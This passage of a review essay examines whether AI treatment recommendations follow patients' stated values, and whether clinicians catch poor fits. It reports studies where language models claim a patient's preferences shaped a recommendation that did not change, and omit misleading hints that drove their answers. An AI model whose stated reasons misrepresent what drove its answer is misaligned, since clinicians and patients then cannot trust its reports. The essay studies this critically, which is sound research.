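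The difference can be large enough to change the treatment. The mean weight on permanent erectile dysfunction was 11 by direct rating and 12 by value hierarchy. If cancer control and erectile function were the only two outcomes, the weight on cancer control would be 21/32, or 0.66, by direct rating and 40/52, or 0.77, by value hierarchy. In the earlier prostate example, surgery is better only when this weight is above 0.83, so both methods favor monitoring. But with the more favorable estimate of function after surgery, the threshold fell to 0.75, so direct rating would favor monitoring and the value hierarchy would favor surgery. This is only a rough illustration, because the outcomes in the example do not exactly match the study's attributes.

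A urologist who reproduced a patient's direct ratings perfectly would, on average, have scored only 0.55 against the same patient's value hierarchy. A target of 0.8 may therefore require doctors to judge patients' values more accurately than a questionnaire measures them. But the urologists scored 0.33, well below 0.55, so patients' unstable answers explain only part of the gap.

In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017) found a related problem in a much larger survey, of 810 patients aged 50 and over in 20 Canadian family practices. The patients rated from 1 to 10 how much different considerations would matter for treatment near the end of life. They also chose among five levels of treatment, from every possible measure, including resuscitation, to comfort care only.

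Being comfortable and suffering as little as possible had a median rating of 10, as did having more time with family. The median for living as long as possible was 8 in the table of results but 10 in the paper's discussion. Ratings for long life and comfort had a very slight positive correlation (0.08), although the team had predicted that patients who cared most about a long life would care less about comfort. Only three of the 24 relationships the team had predicted between values were stronger than 0.3.

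The ratings also barely predicted which treatment people chose. Kendall's tau between each value and the five treatment levels ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. A tau of 0.13 means that, of two patients, the one who cares more about not prolonging death will choose the less aggressive treatment only about 57 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Merging the three middle levels raised the strongest correlation to 0.29, which suggests that some patients had not understood the differences between those levels.

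Howard and colleagues conclude that patients may not recognize that they might have to trade one thing they value for another. But patients may simply want both a long life and a comfortable one, which is consistent. Two women could each rate both at 10, yet one would accept a month on a ventilator for a fair chance of going home and the other would refuse. The questionnaire had no question about how patients weigh one outcome against the other. Most of these patients were also fairly healthy and were imagining a distant situation, so their answers may be less settled than those of people facing a decision.

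Serious illness does not necessarily make patients' values firm. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, concludes that both goals and treatment preferences change, contrary to earlier reviews that had found them stable. Researchers who asked patients more often were more likely to detect a change. In one study, researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours, and the answers fluctuated with the patients' health and emotional state. In another, researchers asked patients about their goals only twice in six years, and less than a quarter had changed them. A preference that a clinician recorded accurately last year may therefore be out of date.

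### Preferences formed during the conversation

Many psychologists and decision researchers explain these findings by arguing that people often have no existing preference between unfamiliar outcomes and form one only when they face a choice. A man who has never thought about living with incontinence hasn't already decided how much it would matter to him, so his doctor has no existing preference to discover. He works out an answer from what he knows, what he fears, and how the question is put to him, so asking it differently can change his answer.

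On this view, doctors sometimes seem not to know a patient's preference because the patient has not formed it yet. If an oncologist advises chemotherapy on Monday and the patient comes to prefer supportive care on Thursday, the oncologist cannot have misread that preference. Graus and colleagues similarly say that a difference between doctor and patient is not necessarily a sign of poor care, since the decision is still developing.

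Information can change preferences as well. The BMJ article reports that 40 percent fewer patients with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they knew its risks to sexual function. In a British trial for abnormal menstrual bleeding, 38 percent of women who used a decision aid and were interviewed about their preferences had surgery, compared with 48 percent of the other women. For this reason, Mulley and colleagues define the doctor's task as inferring what the patient would choose if fully informed, rather than finding out what the patient wants now.

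That definition accounts for preferences based on mistakes, but constructed preferences are still a problem. If the order and wording of the facts affect a patient's choice, he could choose different treatments after two equally accurate explanations, and "what he would choose if fully informed" would not identify a single treatment.

A doctor's opinion can also shape what a patient prefers. *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites evidence that a recommendation can move patients away from what they previously preferred and leave them dissatisfied afterward. Some patients follow a recommendation even when the treatment is less promising for them. An AI recommendation could plausibly have the same effect if a patient hears it before anyone has asked what matters to him.

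Patients do seem to have some values before a doctor asks about them. In the urology study, patients put cure first on average by both methods, though its lead over the other goals differed. In the Canadian survey, people who cared about living as long as possible also tended to care about more time with family (correlation 0.64). These broad priorities look firmer than the exact weights, and they are enough for any decision that isn't close to the crossover.

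### Questions that make patients trade

Researchers who work on values clarification (helping patients work out what matters most to them in a decision) accept that preferences are partly constructed, and argue that they should therefore be constructed carefully. Howard and colleagues recommend questions that force a comparison, such as asking patients to rank their priorities, divide a fixed number of points among them, or choose between imaginary treatments that differ in several ways. They cite work in decision theory suggesting that values become informed and stable only when people have had the chance to make trade-offs and reflect on the result.

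Tentori and colleagues propose a routine for the clinic. The doctor briefly introduces the options and explains each attribute, including the best and worst results a treatment could bring. The patient then fills in his weight for each attribute. The doctor describes how each treatment performs, and the patient says which ones appeal to him. They then compare the treatments he likes with the ones his weights favor. If these match, doctor and patient both have some assurance that he has understood the facts and expressed what he wants; otherwise, they keep talking.

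This is a sensible way to handle unstable answers, because a contradiction leads to another question instead of being hidden in an average. It can also reveal a limit that the weights don't capture, as when a man's weights favor surgery but he refuses any real risk of incontinence.

The evidence for particular methods is thin, however. Tentori and colleagues say that there are no established best practices and that most techniques lack a clear theoretical or empirical basis. A method that forces trade-offs will always produce weights, but they are hard to prove more accurate than the ones they replaced. For example, the value hierarchy gave cure a weight of 40, but the study doesn't show that 40 is more accurate than 21.

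*Measuring decision quality* tested how stable patients' goals are by asking breast cancer survivors about their goals for surgery twice. Retest reliability, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers, ranged from 0.64 to 0.87 across the goals. In a companion study of chemotherapy, also titled *Measuring decision quality*, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and for two of the five goals, many patients gave the highest possible rating, as in the Canadian survey. These answers were more stable than the instability of preferences at the end of life would suggest. But the women had already made their decisions, and Tentori and colleagues note that people tend to adjust their preferences to fit an important choice once they have made it, so the answers may have been less stable beforehand.

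Passing patients' answers on to the people treating them seems to help. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes a program that drew nursing home residents' care preferences from personal videos. Residents, relatives and staff came to agree more about those preferences, although across the studies in the review such gains did not reliably last. *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults* cites a heart failure study in which clinicians and patients agreed more about care preferences after planning future care together.

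In the Norwegian survey, 58 percent of staff cited a lack of time or resources as a reason for not involving patients. Clinicians are also rarely under legal pressure to involve them. Tentori and colleagues point out that many Western countries let patients refuse a treatment but don't require doctors to find out what they prefer, whereas European investment advisers have to assess a client's goals and attitude to risk before recommending anything.

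### Judging the fit from outside

People who were not present when a treatment was discussed, such as researchers or hospital reviewers, also assess whether it matches the patient's goals. Such a match is usually called goal-concordant care, and it is close to the value congruence that decision aid researchers measure.

In *Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care*, pairs of physicians read the records of seriously ill patients at three hospitals. All had a predicted risk of at least 50 percent of dying within six months, and doctors had documented conversations with them about their goals. The researchers sorted those goals into four categories: comfort, maintaining or improving function, extending life, and unclear. The physician reviewers put the care each patient received between conversations into the same categories. Care counted as concordant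 if its category matched that of the goal.

Two independent reviewers agreed on the category of care 95 percent of the time (kappa 0.92), so outsiders can reliably judge what a course of treatment was meant to achieve. But their agreement does not show that the recorded goal was the patient's own. If a doctor misunderstood the patient and wrote "wants to live longer", both reviewers could still agree that intensive treatment matched the recorded goal.

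Other researchers ask patients or their caregivers whether the care fits the patient's goals. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, a scoping review, found that these measures are increasingly used but are based on various frameworks, and that most don't involve complex calculations. A patient can correct a misunderstanding that a chart reviewer would miss. But someone like Susan might have said that her mastectomy fitted her goals until she learned about the alternative. The chart-review team says there is still no agreed or validated way to measure goal-concordant care.

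Broad categories are enough to catch a serious mismatch, such as weeks on a ventilator for someone who asked for comfort, but they are too coarse for many preference-sensitive decisions. FOLFIRINOX and NABGEM would both normally count as care aimed at extending life, so a reviewer using these categories would see no problem if a patient who wanted the milder NABGEM received FOLFIRINOX.

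## Whether AI recommendations and their stated reasons follow the patient's values

Once a clinician has some idea of a patient's priorities, the simplest way to use them with a language model is to type them into the prompt. The model's rationale will probably mention them, but its recommendation may not follow them. Two studies from 2026 directly address whether it does.

### Thirteen versions of the same patient

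Basu took two cases from the notes of care workers serving patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had a control version with no stated preferences and 12 versions that each added a statement from the patient.

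| Preference | First version | Opposite version | Expected effect on aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality or length of life | Quality matters more | Live as long as possible | Lower / higher |
| Risk | Safest option | Higher risk for a better outcome | Lower / higher |
| Cost | Prefers cheaper options | Cost is no concern | Lower / higher |
| Natural or conventional | Non-drug approaches first | Conventional treatment | Lower / higher |
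| Say in the decision | Hear every option | Be told what to do | None |
| Treatment burden | Needs a simple plan | Can manage a complex plan | None |

Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials (2 × 13 × 4). Each model gave a recommendation with brief reasoning and rated how aggressive the recommendation was from 1 to 5. It also indicated, true or false, whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether they had influenced the recommendation.

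Basu used four measures:

- The default value orientation is the average rating when the prompt states no preferences.
- The value sensitivity index is the size of the change from that default, divided by 4, the largest change a scale from 1 to 5 allows.
- The directional concordance rate is the share of the eight statements with an expected direction for which the rating moved that way.
- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model marked the patient's values as acknowledged.

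For example, if a model's rating falls from 3 to 2 when the patient puts quality of life first, the index is 0.25 and the rating has moved in the expected direction.

| Model | Default aggressiveness | Mean sensitivity index | Mean shift in points | Expected direction | Values acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 100% |
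| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 100% |

Basu concludes that the models refer to patients' preferences without adjusting their recommendations in proportion. The paper's discussion overstates this gap by describing shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum. On a 4-point range, these shifts are 13 to 27 percent, which matches the paper's own index. Dividing by 4 twice would produce the smaller figures.

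The instructions also make the perfect acknowledgment rate less informative. They required every model to integrate any stated preferences explicitly into its reasoning, and the answer form had a field for confirming that it had done so. A model that followed the instructions would mark this field "true" regardless of what it recommended.

### How far a recommendation ought to move

The mean sensitivity index includes the four statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness. Without them, the index ranges from 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.30 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

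The direction scores count an unchanged rating as a miss. The four models missed the expected direction seven times in total, but the results for individual statements show that the rating did not change in at least six of these cases, so at most one rating moved the wrong way.

An unchanged recommendation can be the right response to a patient's values. Gemini's default rating was 2, so it could fall by only one point. It stayed the same for patients who put quality of life first and rose by an average of two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible. A good adviser would respond the same way if the default treatment was already gentle.

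As in the prostate example, a recommendation should change only if the weight the patient gives an outcome is on the other side of the crossover, and researchers can't calculate the crossover from these cases. Software assembled the cases from the opening segments of care workers' notes and assigned the treatment options by specialty. A better test would state the likely outcomes of two treatments, so that researchers could calculate the weight at which the recommendation should change and check whether it changes there.

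Another weakness is that no clinician checked the ratings. A model could switch from an operation to a drug and rate both at 3, or raise its rating without changing the treatment. With only two cases and one run of each version, a single answer can also strongly affect the results. For patients who wanted to live as long as possible, GPT-5.2 changed its rating by one point in one case and not at all in the other. Basu describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians judging the answers blind.

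### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the cardiology case:

| Change | Mean sensitivity index | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option on several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Describe the recommendation for opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
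| Give examples of how values should change the advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the answer | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| State the model's own default orientation first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

None of the changes made a statistically significant difference. The best two each gained only one statement out of eight. Making the model list the patient's values first, the most natural change for a clinician to try, did not help. It scored slightly lower, but the difference was one point across all 12 statements, which is too small to suggest harm.

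Two details limit what we can conclude from this. The audit could not have improved the recommendation, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but did not use them to revise the answer. GPT-5.2's default rating in this case was already 4, so the four statements that should have raised it could do so by only one point.

Research outside medicine suggests that the audit is worth testing in a proper trial. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares language models' stated values with the dialogue they then write, across 4,941 scenarios. The two often diverged, even when the models reasoned explicitly about values first. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue narrowed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

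### Inferring priorities from choices

Chandak and colleagues use their instrument, ValuePrism, to estimate decision-makers' priorities from their choices rather than from self-ratings. It contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, which they gave to 12 models and 25 American physicians.

One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive, possibly with serious disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians think further procedures would be disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube and giving comfort care. Hospital policy and state law allow both.

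For each option, physician-reviewed tags record whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not engage (0) each of four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first's gives a difference Δ between −2 and 2 for each principle. The model of choice is then

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

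where each w is the weight the decision-maker puts on a principle. In an invented case, option 1 respects the patient's wish but forgoes a benefit, and option 2 does the reverse, so Δ is 2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. Someone with weights of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on beneficence has log-odds of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and will choose option 1 about 65 percent of the time. The researchers work backward, finding the weights that best reproduce the choices across all 50 cases. They then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

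These shares describe ethical principles, so they can't be used as the weight on cancer control in the prostate example. The share for autonomy comes closest to the preference check, because every case states what the patient or family wants. It was 44 percent for the physicians as a group and lower for all 12 models, from 31 percent for Gemini 3 Pro down to 6 percent for GPT-5.2. Individual physicians ranged from 17 to 81 percent. Across all four principles, eight of the models were at least as close to the group as many individual physicians were.

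### Firm answers where physicians split

Each model answered each case ten times. For the typical model, at least nine of the ten answers were the same in 82 percent of cases. The physicians, who each answered once, often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. Each model's answers varied no more on the cases where physicians disagreed most.

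This compares the variation in one model's repeated answers with the variation among 25 physicians. A single physician might also give the same answer ten times. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, but a clinician can't learn that a decision is close by asking the model again.

The rationales covered a wider range of principles than the choices reflected. Chandak and colleagues used another language model to tag the principles discussed in each sentence of the written answers. On average, the answers mentioned 86 percent of the principles at stake, counting those in favor of each option equally. Two reviewers accepted about 86 percent of the tagging decisions, but the errors they found included tags on routine follow-up plans, which could inflate the coverage figure. A clinician who sees both sides discussed might reasonably infer that the model found the choice difficult, but its near-identical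 answers to repeated prompts show no sign of difficulty.

In July 2026 the team repeated the choices with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was more consistent than GPT-5.2, giving near-identical answers in 92 percent of cases, up from 80 percent. Its share for autonomy doubled to 12 percent, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A newer version can therefore change some recommendations while being at least as consistent.

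### When the values in a case are reversed

Chandak and colleagues also edited the cases to see what would change the choices made by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they reran the same text, 3 percent of answers differed from the model's usual choice. Rewording the sentences expressing the patient's values, without changing their meaning, kept the figure below 9 percent. Reversing their meaning, for instance by changing a preference for treatment A to one for treatment B, raised it to 23 percent.

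The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the models respond more to the substance of a case than to its wording, but about three-quarters of the answers stayed the same after the reversal. Some reversed sentences concerned other values, such as fairness to other patients, and some choices may not have been close enough for one reversed sentence to change them. As with Basu's cases, nobody has established how many answers should have changed, so the three-quarters figure isn't a failure rate. Still, a clinician can't assume that a recommendation would have been different if the patient had wanted the opposite.

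A model's advice can also depend on who the prompt says is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favor autonomy when the patient is deciding, the patient's welfare when the clinician is deciding, and justice when a committee is deciding. A doctor who asks "what should I do for this patient?" may therefore get advice that gives less weight to the patient's wishes than if the patient had asked.

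The patient's tone may also affect the recommendation. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may never burst. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, all three chatbots committed to a recommendation in every case. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases. All three chatbots also recommended clipping, an open operation, much less often when the patient was speaking. Anxiety may reveal a preference or come from a misunderstanding that a clinician could correct.

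### What an option does for a value

Eight physicians later retagged ValuePrism's options without seeing the original tags, and two or three rated each case. They agreed with one another in 59 percent of pairwise comparisons, although all of them had helped build or approve the cases.

In 83 percent of the disagreements, one physician thought an option promoted or violated a principle and the other thought it didn't engage that principle. In the remaining 17 percent, or about 7 percent of all comparisons, one physician thought the option promoted the principle and the other thought it violated the principle.

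When checking a recommendation against a patient's preferences, a clinician who knows exactly what the patient values must still judge which option serves those values, and physicians often disagree about this. If the rationale for a recommendation is that continued intensive care serves a newborn's best interests, one physician might accept it and another might think it doesn't address the newborn's interests at all.

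The problem is probably worse for abstract principles than for concrete outcomes. Physicians may disagree about whether surgery promotes a man's autonomy, but they can look up how often it causes incontinence. A rationale based on outcomes the patient cares about should therefore be easier to check than one based on "autonomy" or "quality of life", though Chandak and colleagues did not test this.

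### Why a mention is weak evidence

A rationale that mentions a preference is good evidence that the preference affected the choice only if the model would be less likely to mention a preference that had no effect. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model used the patient's preference. If the model always mentions preferences it uses, and mentions 40 percent of those it doesn't use, a mention raises the chance to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71 percent. If it mentions every preference whether or not it uses them, the chance stays at 50 percent.

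The models in Basu's study were close to the second situation. In every trial that stated a preference and produced a readable answer, Gemini marked the patient's values as having influenced its recommendation. This included both cases in which the patient put quality of life first, even though Gemini's aggressiveness rating in those cases was the same as with no preference. The preference may have confirmed a gentle treatment or had no effect, and the acknowledgment would look the same either way.

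Researchers have found similar gaps between values and actions outside medicine. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial differences between the values that six language models stated and the actions they selected. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the correlation between declared values and choices in everyday dilemmas was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. A doctor's assurance that she took the patient's wishes into account may therefore not be much stronger evidence than a model's.

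### Whether stated reasons drive the answer

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Researchers can't easily determine this from a model's internal workings, so they usually test it by changing something and observing the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote before answering, for example by inserting mistakes. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks but very little in others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

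Newer models, trained to reason at length before they answer, seem to state their reasons more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds them generally more faithful on ordinary prompts, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than their predecessors, but that study used only one kind of misleading hint.

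*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one test, the questions included a hint naming a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases.

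Rationales can therefore also mislead by omission. An insurer's or software company's standing instruction in the prompt might work like the hint, and the doctor would then read a medical argument for a conclusion that the instruction had produced. But the hints in this study stated the answer outright, and a general instruction to control costs might have a weaker effect.

In a second test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that matched each step of a model's reasoning, one step at a time. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models, most of them openly available, using 150 exam questions. In one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited the baby's heart defect and the mother's substance use among its reasons. Removing the heart defect changed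 the answer, but removing the substance use did not. Across all the questions, removal changed the answer for 23.3 percent of the cited concepts.

These figures may make the explanations look worse than they are. A diagnosis supported by four findings should stay the same if one is removed, even if all four were real reasons for it. This could also explain why the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21 percent) than when it was wrong (40 percent), since several findings often support a correct answer. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward. Their test can't distinguish the two explanations, and they acknowledge that it measures how sensitive the answers are, not how the model works internally.

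The medical tests also differ from checking recommendations against patient preferences. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, describes the work by Afolabi and colleagues as a small study limited to multiple-choice questions. Exam questions have one right answer whatever the patient wants. A rationale could be faithful about the symptoms behind a diagnosis but not about the role of the patient's priorities, or the reverse.

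A closer test would change the preference itself. *Position* (2026) describes the general method, which is to alter the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implied. A clinician can do a rough version by submitting the case again with the opposite preference. If the recommendation switches, and switches again when the test is repeated, the preference probably affects it. If the recommendation stays the same, the preference may have had no effect, or one treatment may be better under either preference. To tell which, the clinician needs the expected outcomes of both treatments.

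## Whether clinicians catch poor treatment recommendations

A patient's priorities can appear in a model's rationale without having affected its recommendation, so clinicians have to notice a poor fit themselves. Measuring how well they do this requires both how often they question recommendations that fit poorly and how often they accept those that fit well.

### What would count as catching one

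Suppose a clinician reviews 100 AI recommendations, of which 20 are misaligned with what the patient values. She flags 12 of those 20, along with 16 of the 80 that suit the patient:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Suits the patient | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

She flags 12 of the 20 misaligned recommendations, a hit rate of 60 percent, and 16 of the 80 suitable ones, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Of her 28 flags, 12 (43 percent) are correct.

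Her acceptance rate of 72 percent doesn't show this. A colleague who questioned 28 recommendations at random would also accept 72, but on average he would question only 5.6 of the misaligned ones and 22.4 of the others. His hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 28 percent, which means he can't tell the two kinds apart.

Trust is no better as a measure, because it mostly affects how often a clinician flags any recommendation, good or bad. A doctor who distrusts every system might flag 18 of the 20 misaligned recommendations and 72 of the other 80. She catches 90 percent of the misaligned ones only because she flags 90 percent of all recommendations. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, a study of radiotherapy planning, concludes that some clinicians may disregard AI recommendations out of skepticism while others analyze them case by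 case.

A clinician who doesn't notice that a recommended treatment fits the patient's preferences poorly has no reason to feel less sure of it, so her confidence is not a reliable sign that the treatment fits.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common misaligned recommendations are. If only 5 in 100 were misaligned, the same clinician would flag 3 of them and 19 of the other 95, so only 14 percent of her flags would be right. That may be acceptable, because a false alarm in a preference check usually leads to a short conversation, while a miss can leave a patient with an operation he would not have chosen. A clinician who asks every patient what matters to them has in effect flagged all 100, so she should be judged on whether she chooses the right treatment after the conversation.

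To calculate either rate, researchers have to know which recommendations don't match the patient's preferences. They can invent cases that state the patient's priorities and the likely outcomes. These cases would need careful checking, because physicians often disagree about which values a treatment promotes.

### Looking for a direct test

The most direct experiment would show clinicians a patient's stated preference and an AI recommendation that conflicts with it, then count how many notice. It would also include recommendations that fit the preference, to measure false alarms. One query of PubMed, the main database of medical research, returned eight papers, and none described such an experiment. One may still exist, because a single query can easily miss relevant work and PubMed covers little computer science.

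Researchers have also studied treatment decisions less than diagnosis. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that comparatively little work has evaluated management reasoning, the skill of choosing tests and treatments in light of the evidence, the patient's preferences and the limits of the health system.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on overreliance, or following a system's output when it is wrong. Most of these experiments use a medical standard for what counts as wrong. Others have no right answer and measure only how much a recommendation changes what clinicians do.

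### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians repeated chances to discover that an AI system was wrong. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who said they worked as doctors, and analyzed the answers of 223 of them across two experiments.

Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI system had labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect.

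Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates:

| | First experiment: "high" | First experiment: "low" | Second experiment: "high" | Second experiment: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Mean effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
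| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "high" group far more often in both experiments and thought the drug worked better for that group. In the first experiment, their average rating for the "low" group was almost exactly right, but they overrated the drug for the "high" group. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked for everyone.

The labels seemed accurate partly because physicians acted on them. A physician who gave the drug at the average rates in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because the drug worked and more of the "high" patients got it. To find the mistake, she would have had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, and only about three of the "high" patients would have been untreated.

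In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered whether or not she treated them. But she would have seen a treated patient recover about 16 times in the "high" group and 8 times in the "low" group. Vinas and colleagues explain that people tend to think a treatment causes recovery when the two often occur together, even if recovery is just as common without the treatment.

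In the first experiment, the physicians also rated how reliable the AI's labels had been and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither their ratings nor their attitudes had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug, which is another reason not to measure detection by stated trust.

The physicians had reason to believe the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them whether the system was reliable. The labels were never informative, so we can't tell from the experiments whether physicians would have distinguished good labels from bad ones. It is also unclear how much the word "AI" contributed, because no group saw the same labels attributed to a person, and the team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public using labels not explicitly described as AI-based. Vinas and colleagues advise caution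 in applying the results to real clinics.

The most worrying result for preferences is that the physicians learned so little from quick, clear feedback. When a treatment fits a patient's preferences poorly, the feedback is usually slow and unclear. A man may take months to find out how much incontinence bothers him, and his doctor may never hear about it, just as Susan's surgeon never learned that she regretted her mastectomy.

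The self-confirming pattern could also carry over. If a system steers most men with low-risk prostate cancer toward surgery, their urologist will see too few men who chose monitoring to compare their satisfaction reliably with that of men who had surgery. But unlike the physicians in the experiments, the urologist can ask a patient what he wants before treating him.

### Planted errors in earlier experiments

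An older experiment mixed right and wrong recommendations, as a detection test should. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Of the 17 scenarios each clinician saw, five had no AI recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had a wrong one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented each as the output of a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of the system's accuracy.

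Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). A clinician's score was the experts' score for the drug she chose:

| Scenario | Mean score (0–1) | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 | 3.62 |
| Wrong recommendation with a feature explanation | 0.262 | 3.67 |

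Wrong recommendations led clinicians to make worse choices, but correct ones did not significantly improve their choices. The clinicians' confidence hardly changed. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), so they may have faintly sensed that something was wrong with them.

The last row covers wrong recommendations shown with a list of four features of the patient's history said to have contributed to the prediction. Jacobs and colleagues also tested a list of prescribing rules, an empty explanation that named only the type of data used, and no explanation. Only the list of patient features left scores significantly lower than without AI, but no format protected clinicians from the errors.

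Clinicians who followed the AI least were not the best at avoiding its mistakes. Those who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who described themselves as extremely familiar. Higher familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores and slightly higher confidence. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, so clinicians who rejected nearly all of them also rejected many correct ones.

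The experiment shows that a plausible recommendation can make a specialist's choice worse without making her less sure of it, and this is probably also true of recommendations that conflict with a patient's preferences. But the errors tested were medical, such as recommending venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease when published guidelines advise against preferring it. A psychiatrist could catch that error from the case description, which covered the patient's earlier treatment and contraindications. The researchers don't list preferences as part of the description, although patients may well differ on whether they would rather put up with weight gain or poor sleep.

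*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites two other studies involving errors that a doctor could recognize from medical knowledge. In one, only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. That figure is close to a measure of how often doctors catch bad advice, but it comes from a single problem outside their specialty. In the other, a radiology study, experts were considerably better than non-experts at rejecting poor advice but were still susceptible to it.

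*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation with invented AI recommendations for fluid and vasopressor doses. It defined unsafe recommendations as extreme under- or overdoses, and acknowledges that this could overestimate how often clinicians would stop an unsafe one. That caution applies even more strongly to recommendations that conflict with a patient's preferences, which are harder to notice than extreme doses because they are usually for treatments that clinicians routinely give other patients.

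### How far a recommendation moves a doctor

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, studied how often doctors abandon their own first view. In 2023, 420 US primary care physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They first said whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for a referral to a formal assessment. They then read about an AI tool, saw its recommendation, and made a final decision. The table shows how many ended up deciding against their first view, with "treat" standing for either a prescription or a referral:

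| Physician's first view | AI advised against treating | AI advised treating |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 18% | 67% |
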